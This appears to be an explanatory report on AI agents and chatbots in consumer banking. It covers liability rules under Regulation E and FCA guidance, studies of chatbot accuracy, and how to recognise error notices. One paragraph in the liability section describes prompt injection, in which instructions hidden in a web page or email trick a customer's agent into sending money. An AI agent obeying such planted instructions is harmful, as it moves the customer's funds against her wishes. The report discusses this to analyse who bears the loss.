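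In November several banks changed their customer terms. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), summarising a TechCrunch report, says Citi, PNC and Citizens joined JPMorgan and Bank of America in making customers responsible for what third-party agents do with their accounts. The banks say they won't reverse transactions an agent initiated, even mistaken ones. Citi's terms go further and cover security failures, so the customer is responsible for what hackers do if they break into the agent. Citi said it wanted customers to understand the risks of sharing their credentials. Under Wells Fargo's new terms, which took effect on 24 November, an agent's transactions are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you", as quoted in *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026).

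Citi's terms do not put this added liability on customers who use Citi's own agents. Citi gives up little by exempting them, because federal law already requires a bank to correct the error if its own software sends a customer's money to the wrong place.

### A shared password under US law

A bank's terms alone can't settle who bears the loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer, because US law already assigns that loss. The CFPB's Regulation E, under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers debit cards and transfers from bank accounts. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer initiates it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. A customer who reports a lost or stolen card or password within two business days of learning of it loses no more than $50.

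The definition of an unauthorised transfer excludes transfers made by someone who got the card, code or other means of access from the customer, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. The official commentary gives the example of a relative or co-worker who goes beyond what the customer allowed. She is fully liable for those transfers until she gives the bank that notice.

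Suppose a customer gives an AI agent her password and asks it to pay a $140 electricity bill, and the agent pays $1,400. The bank will cite the exception. She might reply that the exception applies to a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organisation, and that software is neither. This argument would probably fail. If the agent is only her tool, she initiated the payment herself, and if the "person" is the company behind the agent, she gave that company her password. Either way, she has to recover the extra $1,260 from the electricity company or the AI company. For ordinary mistakes, the banks' new terms therefore add little to the existing rule.

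Suppose instead that criminals steal a customer's password from the AI company's servers and send themselves $3,000. She didn't give them access, they had no authority to make the transfer, and she got no benefit from it, so it looks like an unauthorised transfer. Under Regulation E, the bank can't increase her liability for being careless with her password. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act also voids any agreement that waives a customer's rights under it, so a term that makes her pay the $3,000 is hard to reconcile with the Act. Citi's rule on hacked agents is therefore the part of the new terms most open to legal challenge.

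The hardest cases lie in between, as when criminals hide instructions in a web page or email so that an agent reading it follows them (prompt injection). If this tricks the customer's agent into sending the $3,000, the agent she chose makes the payment with the password she gave it. The bank will say that she bears the loss, as she would if she had given the password to a careless relative. She will reply that a thief in effect made the transfer, and that under the official commentary a transfer is unauthorised if the person who made it got access from the customer through fraud. There is no well-known ruling on the point. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer-protection law and lead to litigation.

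Evidence will be a problem for both sides. The statute requires the bank to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised, but the bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the customer told it to do. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports this problem from a banking conference in November. The instruction is in the AI company's records. For ordinary mistakes, the bank needs to prove only that the customer shared the password. For hacking, that isn't enough, and a log showing the customer's usual device and a correct password would prove very little.

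In December regulators began examining whether banks were unfairly trying to use their terms to hold customers liable for AI agents' losses, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026), published on 7 December. A day later PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) named California as one of the authorities examining major banks. An inquiry does not establish that the terms are unlawful. California's options are also limited, because the largest of these banks are national banks, and a state's power to enforce CFPB rules such as Regulation E against national banks is disputed. Customers can still sue their banks themselves under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act.

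### The FCA's November 2026 statement

In its statement of 24 November, as Albu describes it, the FCA asked firms to prepare for customers' AI agents. Firms should work out how to establish that they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. They should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, or payments from a digital wallet that an agent controls, and what liabilities they would take on. A UK bank may therefore still refuse agents, but it should have considered its reasons for doing so.

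The FCA wants firms to show that they understand how much autonomy their own AI agents have, what risks the agents create, and which controls would work in real time and under stress. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the regulator wants clear limits on agents and has set out good and poor practice.

Much of the statement concerns the companies that make the agents. An app that only explains savings rates may not need authorisation, but one that can arrange a loan or make a payment may, whether or not its maker calls itself a technology provider. The FCA said it would use its powers against companies that offer regulated services without authorisation. An authorised agent company would have duties to customers and answer to a regulator, whereas the new terms in the US leave customers to pursue a software company on their own.

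The FCA also told consumers that they can require an agent to ask before each transaction or let it work within preset limits, and that they should find out what protection they have if a transaction goes wrong, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). A $200 limit would have stopped the $1,400 electricity payment. A UK bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment unless the customer acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent with her security details. It is not yet settled whether giving a password to an AI agent is gross negligence.

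Customers' AI agents will eventually question banks' chatbots. If a chatbot gives the wrong early-repayment charge, the agent may switch the mortgage within minutes, and the customer may never see the warning that the figure was an estimate. A bank that wants to rely on such a warning will need the agent to pass it on and the customer to confirm, so the bank has to know when it is dealing with an agent. The banks that are blocking agents can't yet detect them reliably.

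## Keeping a chatbot's answers accurate

A firm can prevent many of its chatbot's wrong answers if it knows what causes them. An outdated document, a failed search and an arithmetic error can all produce the same wrong answer, and a control that catches one of these faults often misses another.

### How one charge can come out wrong

Suppose the mortgage borrower from the earlier example asks her bank's chatbot, "What would it cost me to get out of my mortgage?" Her charge for leaving early is 3% of £150,000, or £4,500.

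The simplest cause of a wrong reply is an outdated document. If an old product guide that gives a charge as 2% hasn't been removed, the search may find it and the model will quote it correctly. Comparing the answer with its source won't reveal the mistake, because the two agree. Somebody at the bank therefore has to be responsible for each document and give it an end date, after which the software stops searching it. For standard rates and fees, the bank can also use fixed text that staff write and update, and that the model may select but not reword.

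The search may also miss the right passage, because the borrower wrote "get out of" and the bank's terms use "early repayment charge". In *Evidence-Gated Bilingual RAG for Reliable Consumer Banking Search*, Rayyan, Abdelmonem and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this on the public web pages of the National Bank of Egypt, where a customer might ask for "a card for travel" but the relevant page uses the name of a credit card. Their software identified the banking service each question concerned and favoured pages about it. The right page then came first for 79% of 210 test questions, up from 50%. Another bank would probably see a smaller gain, because the test questions were paraphrases of a small set that had also shaped some of the software's rules.

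The evidence is mixed on whether better search would make answers much more accurate. Sporer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, attributes 48.9% of all failures on questions about financial texts to retrieval. But Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, found almost no gain from perfect search results. They built a chatbot for a bank's referral programme, which pays customers for bringing in friends. When they replaced its search results with exactly the right passages in 207 conversations, the share of answers that a checking model flagged as unsupported or against the rules went from 8.3% to 8.2%. The chatbot had only 12 well-kept files to search, so there was little to miss. A bank can run the same test on a few hundred of its own questions before it pays for a better search engine.

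Sometimes the search finds a passage about the wrong product, such as another of the bank's fixed-rate mortgages. The chatbot can avoid this by reading the product from the borrower's account and searching only the terms for that product. *Finbot* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) examines a subtler error, in which the chatbot takes the wrong figure from the right record. For example, a customer asks how much the shop refunded, the record shows a $200 payment and a $50 refund, and the chatbot answers $200. A check that only looks for the number in the customer's record will pass this answer. In 60 test cases with swapped figures, a check that also matched each figure to its role (payment or refund, expected date or actual date) caught all 60, while a check that matched figures only to the right record caught 12. In the same study, asking simulated customers to confirm which payment they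 meant cut mix-ups to between 2% and 4%, from over 20% when the software acted on its best guess. The records were synthetic, so a real bank's rates could be quite different.

If no passage answers the question, the model may make up an answer. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes a model that was asked how much a company had raised in a certain month. The documents covered that year but not fundraising, and the model replied that the company had raised nothing. If a mortgage guide doesn't mention an exit charge, a chatbot might likewise tell the borrower that leaving the mortgage is free.

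The control is to have the chatbot refuse to answer when its search finds no source, and otherwise show the passage behind its answer. Quoting the passage in the reply is better than linking to it, because customers may not open the link. Moffatt never opened the page that Air Canada's chatbot linked to. Refusal is hard to tune, though. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested two older models at 404 points in Korean financial dialogues. GPT-4o wrongly refused 186 times when the answer was in its passages, and answered 14 times when it wasn't. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly refused only 3 times, but answered 44 times when the answer wasn't in its passages.

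The chatbot may also get the sum wrong. Many UK mortgages let the borrower repay 10% a year free of charge. On those terms she would owe 3% of £135,000, or £4,050, and a model that applies the 3% to the full £150,000 will be wrong even if it multiplies correctly. The bank already has software that calculates what a borrower must pay to leave, so the chatbot should take the figure from there.

An answer can be right in general and wrong for a particular customer. "Most of our mortgages let you repay 10% a year without a charge" may be true and yet not apply to her mortgage, and only a lookup in the account system can settle whether it does. Stoianov and colleagues checked 8,680 factual claims in replies written by a bank's staff, and could not fully confirm about a quarter of them from the documents and records available to the chatbot. About half of the unconfirmed claims depended on customer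 records that the chatbot lacked or had only in part. A bank that trains a chatbot to imitate its staff's past replies may therefore be teaching it to make claims it cannot check.

Cho and colleagues give a rare count of such faults in a working financial chatbot, at a company they don't name. Assessors flagged 960 of its 2,265 answers, some only because they needed trimming. Experts examined 434 of the 960 and confirmed 224 as hallucinations. Most of these were statements that the sources didn't support, and a few were wrongful refusals. If the 434 were typical of the flagged answers, about 22% of all the answers were hallucinated. The 224 included 73 invented details, 65 answers to questions that the passages couldn't answer, and only 22 wrong numbers.

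### A second check on each claim

A firm can also have software check every claim in a draft before the customer sees it. Asking the model that wrote the draft to do this helps only a little. When Stoianov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 draft, criticise and rewrite its replies, the share of flagged answers fell from 17.5% to 15.8%.

Cho and colleagues tested separate checking models on 808 answers, half of which contained a planted error. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the models they hadn't specially trained. It caught 84% of the planted errors and, from the published figures, wrongly flagged about 11% of the good answers. If a chatbot gave a million answers and 1% were wrong, a checker with these rates would catch 8,400 of the 10,000 bad answers but also hold back about 110,000 good ones. Newer models probably do better, but even a low rate of false flags holds back many good answers when they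 vastly outnumber the bad ones.

Checks can block correct answers, so it matters a great deal what the software does when an answer fails. In the Finbot tests, the checks blocked 16 of 29 correct first drafts. When the software quoted the bank's policy word for word instead of refusing to answer, refusals fell from 13 to 4 in 30 cases, and neither of two reviewers found a wrong answer among those released. These replies are stiffer but accurate. A firm can also apply the strictest checks only to amounts, deadlines and eligibility, and allow slightly loose wording on matters such as how to change an address.

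### Scripted or generated answers

The type of question should decide whether a person or a model writes the answer.

| Question | Suitable answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "What is your overdraft rate?" | Fixed text | There is one right answer and it changes on known dates |
| "What would it cost me to repay today?" | Figure from the account system in a fixed sentence | It depends on her product, balance and the date |
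| "How do I add my husband to the account?" | Generated from retrieved passages, with the source shown | People ask in many ways, and a small slip rarely costs money |
| "Something's gone wrong with my payment" | Generated question back to the customer, then a lookup | The message is too vague for keywords |
| "Should I fix for two years or five?" | General explanation, then an adviser | A direct answer may be regulated advice |

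A compliance officer can approve every sentence of a scripted chatbot in advance, but an approved sentence may not answer the customer's question. The best available comparison suggests that this happens often. Stoianov and colleagues randomly assigned customers to their generative chatbot or the bank's existing scripted one for eight days, with about 17,500 conversations each. Professional assessors found at least one error in 9.3% of the reviewed conversations with the generative chatbot and in 25.9% of those with the scripted one. Fewer of the generative chatbot's customers came back within 48 hours (28.9% against 34.1%), so it doesn't seem to have just made people give up.

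That was one narrow programme, and the chatbot had been trained extensively. Before training, the same model used the same documents, and the checker flagged 68.6% of its answers. A firm that connects a model without that training to its help pages shouldn't expect a rate as low as 9.3%.

Using a model to write out the amounts brings little benefit. Nandi and colleagues say they haven't shown any advantage of model-written answers over replies built directly from the record. A sensible design uses the model to work out what the borrower is asking, and ordinary code to put the amount, such as £4,500, in the reply.

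### Accuracy tests from 2026

Headline figures for AI on money questions look far worse than 9.3%. Saturn, a UK company that sells AI to financial advisers, put 121 questions to 18 models five times each. The current models passed 43% of the time on average, according to *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026). The best, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning switched on, passed 61% of the time. On hard questions that combined several tax rules, the average was 12%.

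Saturn failed any answer that lacked a required figure, rule, warning or deadline. An adviser might reasonably want this strict standard for pension questions, but more than half of the failures were omissions or other incomplete answers, so "wrong 57% of the time" misdescribes the results. Invented rules made up 6.1% of failures, or roughly 3.5% of all answers, and outdated guidance made up 2.3% of failures. Saturn also has a possible conflict of interest, because chatbots might replace its customers.

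In 2026 the UK consumer organisation Which? tested five free tools on 15 common questions and scored their accuracy between 58% and 67%. ChatGPT invented a savings product, and two tools quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. Google objected that 15 questions are too few to be representative. That is a fair criticism of the percentages, but the invented product is still a failure.

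Performance also varies by subject. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), the strongest models were nearly perfect on topics such as retirement planning, but six commercial models scored from 37% to 84% on debt management and mortgages.

All three tests used general-purpose models without a bank's documents or account records, so they don't measure the error rate of a bank's own chatbot. They are better evidence of what happens when a bank's search finds nothing and the model answers from its training. The bank may then be giving customers, under its own name, the kind of answers that Saturn and Which? assessed.

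### The FCA's two pilots

The FCA has tested whether text from a language model helps people with their finances, and the results suggest that accuracy alone is not enough. *Money Talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025) describes two pilots that the regulator's staff ran. Both are now old, and the first used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from November 2023.

In the first pilot, the two models wrote simple definitions and examples for 241 financial terms, using three kinds of prompt. Two FCA staff members scored nearly every answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, misinformation, jargon and the quality of the example. Ahmed and colleagues say in their summary that over 90% of responses scored 4 or 5, but the results in the annexes vary by model and prompt. The share of definitions scoring 4 or 5 for accuracy ranged from 82% to 96%, and in one combination only 73% scored that well for avoiding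 jargon.

GPT-4 lowered the reading age of financial definitions from 14–16 to about 9–10. Because the prompts asked for language suited to an eight-year-old, some results were odd. One definition explained compound interest with "money fruit", and another compared an annuity to a birthday cake handed out over time. Simplifying can also introduce errors, as when a definition implied that the money on a debit card was magic. Automated scores for similarity and readability correlated only weakly with the human marks, so the FCA staff concluded that a firm needs both kinds of assessment.

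The second pilot was a randomised experiment with 9,305 UK adults. Each participant played a saver who had emergency savings, could put away £200 a month, wouldn't need the money for a year and wanted the best rate in cash. They chose between an easy-access account, a fixed-term account, a cash ISA (a tax-free savings account) and a regular saver, which was the right choice.

One group read a page of questions and answers written by people, and 49% of them chose correctly. A second group had the same page plus a chatbot and did one percentage point worse, which was not a statistically significant difference. The third group had only the chatbot, and about 37% chose correctly, 12 points below the first group.

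Part of the reason is that people made little use of it. About a quarter of the chatbot-only group never opened it and so saw no guidance, and those who did clicked on average less than one of the three follow-up questions. But even among people who clicked at least one, only 40% chose correctly. General understanding of the accounts hardly differed between the groups (85% correct with the page, 83% with only the chatbot). People in the chatbot groups were still more likely to say they would use one for financial decisions in future, so a satisfaction survey would have been misleading about how well the chatbot worked.

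Participants in this pilot could only pick from set questions, and FCA staff had generated the answers beforehand, checked them for accuracy and chosen the best. That limits what the pilot shows about today's systems, where borrowers can type whatever they like. The models' age matters less here than in the first pilot, since a newer model wouldn't obviously have helped people who were already reading checked answers in larger blocks of text. The wording and the layout changed together, so it's impossible to tell which made the results worse.

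### Where information becomes advice

A chatbot can give an accurate answer that the firm isn't allowed to give. Under EU law, and for most authorised firms in the UK, investment advice means a personal recommendation, which is a suggestion to buy, sell or keep a particular investment, presented as suitable for the customer or based on her circumstances. The UK test for mortgage advice is whether the firm comments on the merits of a particular mortgage for the borrower. Under US broker rules, the test is whether a message could reasonably be seen as a call to act, and the more closely the message is tailored to one customer, the more likely it is to count as a recommendation. A firm that gives advice must normally find out about the customer's finances and aims first, and make sure its recommendation suits her. Recommending an ordinary cash savings account is not regulated advice in the UK,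 although the Consumer Duty still applies.

When a chatbot moves from giving information to making a personal recommendation, it usually does so gradually. A customer asks what an investment fund is, and the chatbot explains. She asks how the bank's cautious fund differs from its balanced one, and it lists the share of each that is in company stock. Both answers are information. She then mentions that she is 58, has £40,000 and hopes to retire at 63, and the chatbot replies that the cautious fund would probably suit her better. That is very likely a personal recommendation, though every message followed naturally from the one before. A filter that checks one message at a time could miss it, because the reply is only a problem when combined with what she said earlier.

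The habits that make chatbots helpful push them this way. When Which? asked how much a person could borrow for a mortgage, three of the five tools asked for both salary and deposit. TechRadar's *I asked AI for financial advice on everyday money decisions* describes ChatGPT asking follow-up questions about a holiday and a phone, and giving answers that seemed thoughtful. Even the FCA, in its savings experiment, told the model that it was an experienced financial adviser and that it must not give financial advice under any circumstances, then asked it to outline the options for someone with a £40,000 income and £200 a month to spare.

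Missing customer data is one cause of wrong answers, so a bank should let its chatbot use the data to give information but not to give advice. Telling a borrower that her charge today is £4,500 and ends in March is information, even though it draws on her account, while telling her to wait until March is much closer to advice. The chatbot can therefore look up facts about her own products freely, but if she asks which product to choose, it should give a neutral comparison or refer her to a qualified adviser. A disclaimer saying "this is not financial advice" won't do much if the answer plainly is advice, because regulators look at the substance.

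Since April 2026, the UK's FCA has allowed firms with a specific permission to offer "targeted support", which means suggesting pension and investment products to groups of customers in similar circumstances. This suits software fairly well because staff can set the groups and suggestions beforehand, so the model only has to explain the suggestions.

### What a 1% error rate costs

Suppose a bank's chatbot has a million conversations a year and gives a materially wrong answer in 1% of them, or 10,000. If one in ten of the affected customers acts on the error and loses £50, those 1,000 customers lose £50,000 in total.

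Because the sum is a simple product, doubling any one assumption doubles the result. What matters is how far each could plausibly be off.

| Assumption | Base | Plausible range | Total loss over that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materially wrong answers | 1% | 0.3% to 5% | £15,000 to £250,000 |
| Customers who act on them | 10% | 2% to 50% | £10,000 to £250,000 |
| Loss per customer | £50 | £5 to £1,700 | £5,000 to £1.7 million |

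Some evidence supports the first range. Stoianov and colleagues found critical errors in 0.7% of 722 reviewed conversations, with a margin of 0.3% to 1.6%, and the most they would accept before launch was 5%. The range for customers who act is a guess. For the loss per customer, the £1,700 figure comes from the borrower whose early-repayment charge a chatbot understated. A 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults by Pearl.com, a professional services platform, suggests that £50 isn't too high. PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026) reports that 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. But respondents were recalling their experience with any chatbot, and Pearl.com has an interest in the result.

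The loss per customer therefore affects the total most, and it depends on the subject of the conversation. If 2% of the million conversations concern early repayment and the error rates stay the same, those 20,000 conversations produce 200 wrong answers, and 20 customers lose £1,700 each, or £34,000 in total. In the other 980,000 conversations, customers lose £49,000, at £50 per affected customer. One lookup in the account system could prevent nearly all of the £34,000 loss. To save as much elsewhere, the bank would have to prevent about 70% of the chatbot's other errors.

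## Recognising when a customer reports an error or disputes a debt

If a US customer types "I didn't make this 600-dollar payment" to a chatbot, her message is probably an error notice, which obliges the bank to investigate within fixed deadlines. Sending her a help article about unfamiliar payments doesn't meet that obligation, even if the article is accurate. The CFPB warned of this failure in its 2023 study. The rules differ for bank accounts, credit cards and debts in collection, and most customers won't know which set applies to them.

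### What counts as an error in a bank payment

Regulation E covers cash machines, debit cards and bank transfers. Its definition of an error, in the CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors*, covers much more than fraud. It includes a transfer of the wrong amount, a bookkeeping mistake by the bank, and even a customer's request for more information about a transfer. The table shows how the definition and the official comments on it apply to some ordinary messages.

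| Message | Is it a report of an error? |
|---|---|
| "Did my rent go out on Friday?" | No, she is only checking that a payment went through |
| "What is this $48 payment to SQ Holdings?" | Probably, because she is asking for clarification about a transfer |
| "The cash machine gave me $20 and I asked for $100" | Yes |
| "I need my March statement again for my taxes" | No |
| "I've lost my card" | Only if she adds that someone may have used it |

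None of these messages contains "error", "dispute" or "fraud", so a script that searches for those words would miss them all. Even a person could easily confuse the first two. The $35 overdraft fee from the first section is another borderline case. Regulation E generally doesn't cover fees that a bank charges automatically, so "I never agreed to this" starts a deadline if the customer means the bill payment that caused the fee, but not if she means the fee itself.

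The customer can give notice orally or in writing. The bank must be able to identify her and her account, but she doesn't need to give an account number. She must indicate why she thinks there is an error and give its type, date and amount as far as she can. A customer logged in to the bank's app has already identified herself, but a chatbot on the public website should ask an anonymous visitor to log in or give her name. The bank must receive the notice within 60 days of sending the statement that first shows the error.

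### The investigation

The bank must investigate promptly and decide within 10 business days whether an error occurred. It then has one business day to correct any error and three to report the result. If it can't finish investigating in 10 business days, it may take up to 45 calendar days, provided it gives the customer a provisional credit by then. This is a temporary refund of the disputed amount, which she can spend while the bank investigates. The bank may hold back up to $50 if it has reason to believe the transfer was unauthorised. It must tell her the amount and date of the credit within two business days of making it.

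The 45-day limit rises to 90 days for payments from abroad, most debit card purchases and new accounts. For new accounts, the 10-business-day limit also rises to 20.

Many standard replies conflict with these rules. A bank may ask for a signed statement, but it may not wait for one before it starts investigating. *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* (Benton, 2025), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, applies the same principle to banks that tell customers to contact the merchant or file a police report first. "Please contact the merchant" may be useful advice, but a chatbot that sends it without opening a case has delayed the investigation.

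A bank may also require a customer who reports an error orally to confirm it in writing within 10 business days, and it can withhold the provisional credit if she doesn't. But it has to tell her about this requirement, and give her the address, when she makes the report. A voice agent can easily skip this step. In an example from *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two AI agents file the same dispute correctly, but only one gives the customer this information.

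When the disputed amount is small, the bank can save money by refunding it without investigating. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors* allows this as long as the bank meets the other requirements, such as telling the customer the result. If she decides that the payment was hers after all, she can withdraw the notice, which ends the bank's duties. Closing the chat window after reading a help article isn't a withdrawal, although it would count as a success in the containment rate.

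### How much the customer can lose

*§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), sets three tiers of liability. A customer who reports a lost or stolen card or password within two business days can lose up to $50. If she reports later, she can lose up to $500. If she leaves an unauthorised transfer on a statement unreported for more than 60 days, there is no limit on what she can lose from transfers after that point, provided the bank shows that an earlier report would have prevented them.

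The $500 is a maximum, and what the customer owes depends on when the thief took the money. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers* gives the example of a customer who knows on Monday that her card is gone but doesn't report it until Friday. If the thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, she owes $500, made up of $50 of the first sum and $450 of the second. If the thief takes the $600 on Tuesday and the $100 on Thursday, she owes only $150.

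The two business days start when the customer learns of the theft, not when it happens. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, in the Federal Reserve's Consumer Compliance Outlook, gives the example of a card stolen on Monday and used for a $35 payment on Tuesday. The customer finds out on Wednesday and reports it on Friday, which is in time, so she owes $35. If an unauthorised transfer didn't involve a card, password or other means of access, the $50 and $500 tiers don't apply, and a customer who reports it within the 60 days owes nothing.

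The 60-day period causes confusion because it affects both error resolution and liability. After 60 days the bank no longer has to follow the error procedures, but it still can't charge the customer more than the liability tiers allow. Federal Reserve examiners have found banks that overlook this, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E*. A chatbot that learned from such a bank's procedures might tell a customer on day 70 that she is too late to get anything back, which may be wrong.

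### Credit cards

The same sentence has a different effect if the $600 is on a credit card. The CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, part of Regulation Z, requires the customer to give written notice. The notice must reach the card company's disclosed address within 60 days of the first statement showing the error. The company then has 30 days to acknowledge the notice, and must resolve the dispute within two complete billing cycles and no more than 90 days.

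The customer gets no provisional credit, but she needn't pay the disputed amount in the meantime. The company may not try to collect it or report her to a credit bureau as late for not paying it. If the company misses the deadline, it generally has to credit her even if it later finds evidence against her. The definition of a billing error also covers goods that never arrived, but not a dispute about the quality of goods she accepted, so "the sofa never came" and "the sofa came broken" may need different replies.

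A customer who relies on a chat message could lose these rights. If the chatbot answers "Thanks, we've noted your dispute" and she never writes to the right address, the 60 days may run out. Separately, Regulation Z would still limit her liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50 and let her report it by phone, but that protection doesn't cover goods she ordered and never received.

### Debts in collection

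Regulation F applies mainly to companies that collect debts for others. If a consumer disputes a debt in writing within about 30 days of receiving the collector's notice describing it, the collector must stop collecting until it has sent her verification. A chatbot that answers "This isn't mine, I paid it in 2023" with a payment link is probably still collecting. If she repeats the dispute later, the collector need only refer her to its earlier reply, unless she adds something new and material, such as a cancelled cheque showing that she paid (the CFPB's example). The chatbot therefore has to detect what has changed in the second message.

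A consumer can also write that she refuses to pay or wants the collector to stop contacting her. Under eCFR's *§ 1006.6 Communications in connection with debt collection*, the collector may then contact her about the debt only for a few purposes, such as confirming that it is ending its collection efforts or warning her of a specific step like a lawsuit. An automatic message the next morning inviting her to pay would break the rule.

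Other requests don't have to be in writing. A collector must stop using any medium that a person has asked it not to use (GovInfo, 2025). ACA International, the debt collectors' trade association, points out that a spoken "stop calling" may therefore bar the collector from telephoning even if it doesn't count as a request to end all contact. The consumer doesn't need to use the regulation's vocabulary either. In the CFPB's *Comment for 1006.6*, "I am busy" is enough to make a collector ask when it may call, and the collector must then respect the answer.

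### Whether a message to a chatbot counts

None of these three regulations mentions chatbots, and there is no well-known ruling on whether typing to one gives notice.

Regulation E is the hardest of the three to apply. It accepts oral or written notice, and a typed message seems to qualify. However, a bank may insist that customers report errors only at the phone number or address it has disclosed, provided that it has reasonable procedures to refer those who try another way. Such a bank can argue that a chat message was not a notice. It has a decent case if the chatbot gave the customer the right number and told her to call it to report the error. If the chatbot replied with a general article, the bank didn't refer her anywhere and seems to have lost the right to insist on its own channel.

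The argument is also much weaker on liability, where the customer gives notice by taking reasonable steps to inform the bank, whether or not any employee receives the information. According to the CFPB's comments, notice counts even if she uses a different number or address from the one specified. A relative can report on her behalf if she is in hospital. Typing into a chat window that the bank provides looks like a reasonable step, so a message might cap her losses from the moment she sends it without starting the 10 business days.

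If a voice agent answers the phone number that the bank has disclosed for errors, a customer who reports an error to it has given oral notice through the required channel. The bank therefore has less room to argue that it wasn't properly notified.

A message to a credit card company's chatbot usually doesn't count as written notice of a billing error. An electronic message counts only if the company's statement of billing rights says that it accepts electronic notices and the customer sends the message in the way the statement describes. Anyone designing a card company's chatbot should read that statement first. The company can add the chat window to the statement, or have the chatbot explain at once where to send the notice.

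The debt collection rule comes closest to treating a chat message as a written dispute. Under the CFPB's comments, a dispute counts as written if the consumer sends it through an electronic medium on which the collector accepts messages, such as an email address or a website portal. A chat window accepts whatever consumers type into it, even if the collector says it is only for answering questions and not for disputes. The same test applies to a request to stop contact, which takes effect when the collector receives it.

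Given this uncertainty, it is safer for a firm to treat a chat message as notice under all three regulations. The firm loses little by doing so, since the customer could give proper notice a day later anyway.

### The $600 payment on a calendar

Suppose on Sunday 1 March 2026 a thief uses a customer's stolen online-banking password to send $600 from her account. She sees the payment the next day and types "I didn't make this 600-dollar payment" into the chat window of the bank's app. The chatbot replies with an article suggesting that she ask her family about it, and nobody at the bank reads the message. On 12 March the thief sends another $900. On 18 March the customer phones the bank, and a clerk opens a case dated that day.

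| Date | What the bank owed, counting from 2 March | What happened | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 2 March | A prompt start to the investigation | A help article | The thief keeps access and takes $900 |
| Monday 16 March | A decision, or a provisional credit of at least $550 | Nothing | A bill payment the next day overdraws the account, with a $35 fee |
| Wednesday 18 March | Notice of the credit, if made on 16 March | The clerk starts a new 10-day period | The credit arrives on 1 April, 16 days late |
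| Thursday 16 April | A final decision on the $600 | The bank thinks it has until 2 May | She may wait 16 more days for the result |

If the thief had used her debit card in a shop, the last deadline would be 31 May, but the bank would still have to give her the credit by 16 March.

The bank's choice of date also changes what she owes. If the bank counts from 2 March, she reported at once and the second transfer came after her notice, so she can lose at most $50 of the $1,500. If it counts from the clerk's date, 18 March, she reported late and the $900 left her account in the meantime, so she can lose $500, which is $450 more. Even if the bank could show that it accepts error notices only by phone, and so didn't have to start its 10 days until 18 March, it would have trouble charging her the extra $450, because the rule on liability is much broader about what counts as notice.

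She can sue under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. Her direct loss is $485, including the fee. A court can triple that to $1,455 if the bank didn't provide the provisional credit on time and didn't investigate in good faith, though the bank might argue that it investigated in good faith once she phoned. The court can also award her between $100 and $1,000, plus her lawyer's fees. The bank's larger loss is the $900, which it must bear if the first message counts as notice. It could have prevented that loss by blocking the password on 2 March.

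She would be worse off if she had trusted the article and given up. If the bank sent her March statement on the 31st, the 60 days end on 30 May. After that, the bank could refuse to investigate the $600, and she might have unlimited liability for later thefts.

### Detection rates and alert thresholds

Spotting a customer's notice of an error or dispute is a classification task, so a firm can measure how well its software performs. The software typically scores each conversation for how likely it is to contain a notice and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more notices but raises more false alarms.

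Suppose a bank has 100,000 conversations a month and one in 100 contains a notice, which makes 1,000 notices and 99,000 other conversations. The detection rates below are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to real ones.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of notices caught | 95% | 70% |
| Notices missed | 50 | 300 |
| Share of other conversations flagged | 8% | 1% |
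| False alarms | 7,920 | 990 |
| Share of alerts that are real notices | 11% | 41% |

The higher threshold makes far fewer mistakes, 1,290 against 7,970, but a missed notice can cost much more than a false alarm. If a clerk earning $45 an hour needs three minutes to dismiss a false alarm, each one costs $2.25. Moving from the higher threshold to the lower one adds 6,930 false alarms, at a cost of about $15,600, and catches 250 more notices, which is roughly $62 per extra notice. In the calendar case, the customer lost $485 and the bank lost $900 that it could have saved. Many missed notices cost far less because the customer phones the next morning, but the higher threshold is cheaper only if the average missed notice costs less than $62.

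*Act or Escalate?* (2026) gives a formula for the best threshold, under which software should act alone only if its chance of being right is at least 1 − (cost of a person's time ÷ cost of a mistake). If a person's time costs $2.25 and a missed notice costs $225 on average, the threshold is 1 − 2.25/225, or 99%, so a person should look at any conversation with more than a 1% chance of containing a notice. Since one conversation in 100 contains a notice, the chatbot should carry on alone only when a conversation looks safer than average. The formula assumes that the software's probabilities are accurate, which a bank would need to check. It also ignores the customer's time and the tendency of clerks to start dismissing real notices when nine alarms in ten are false.

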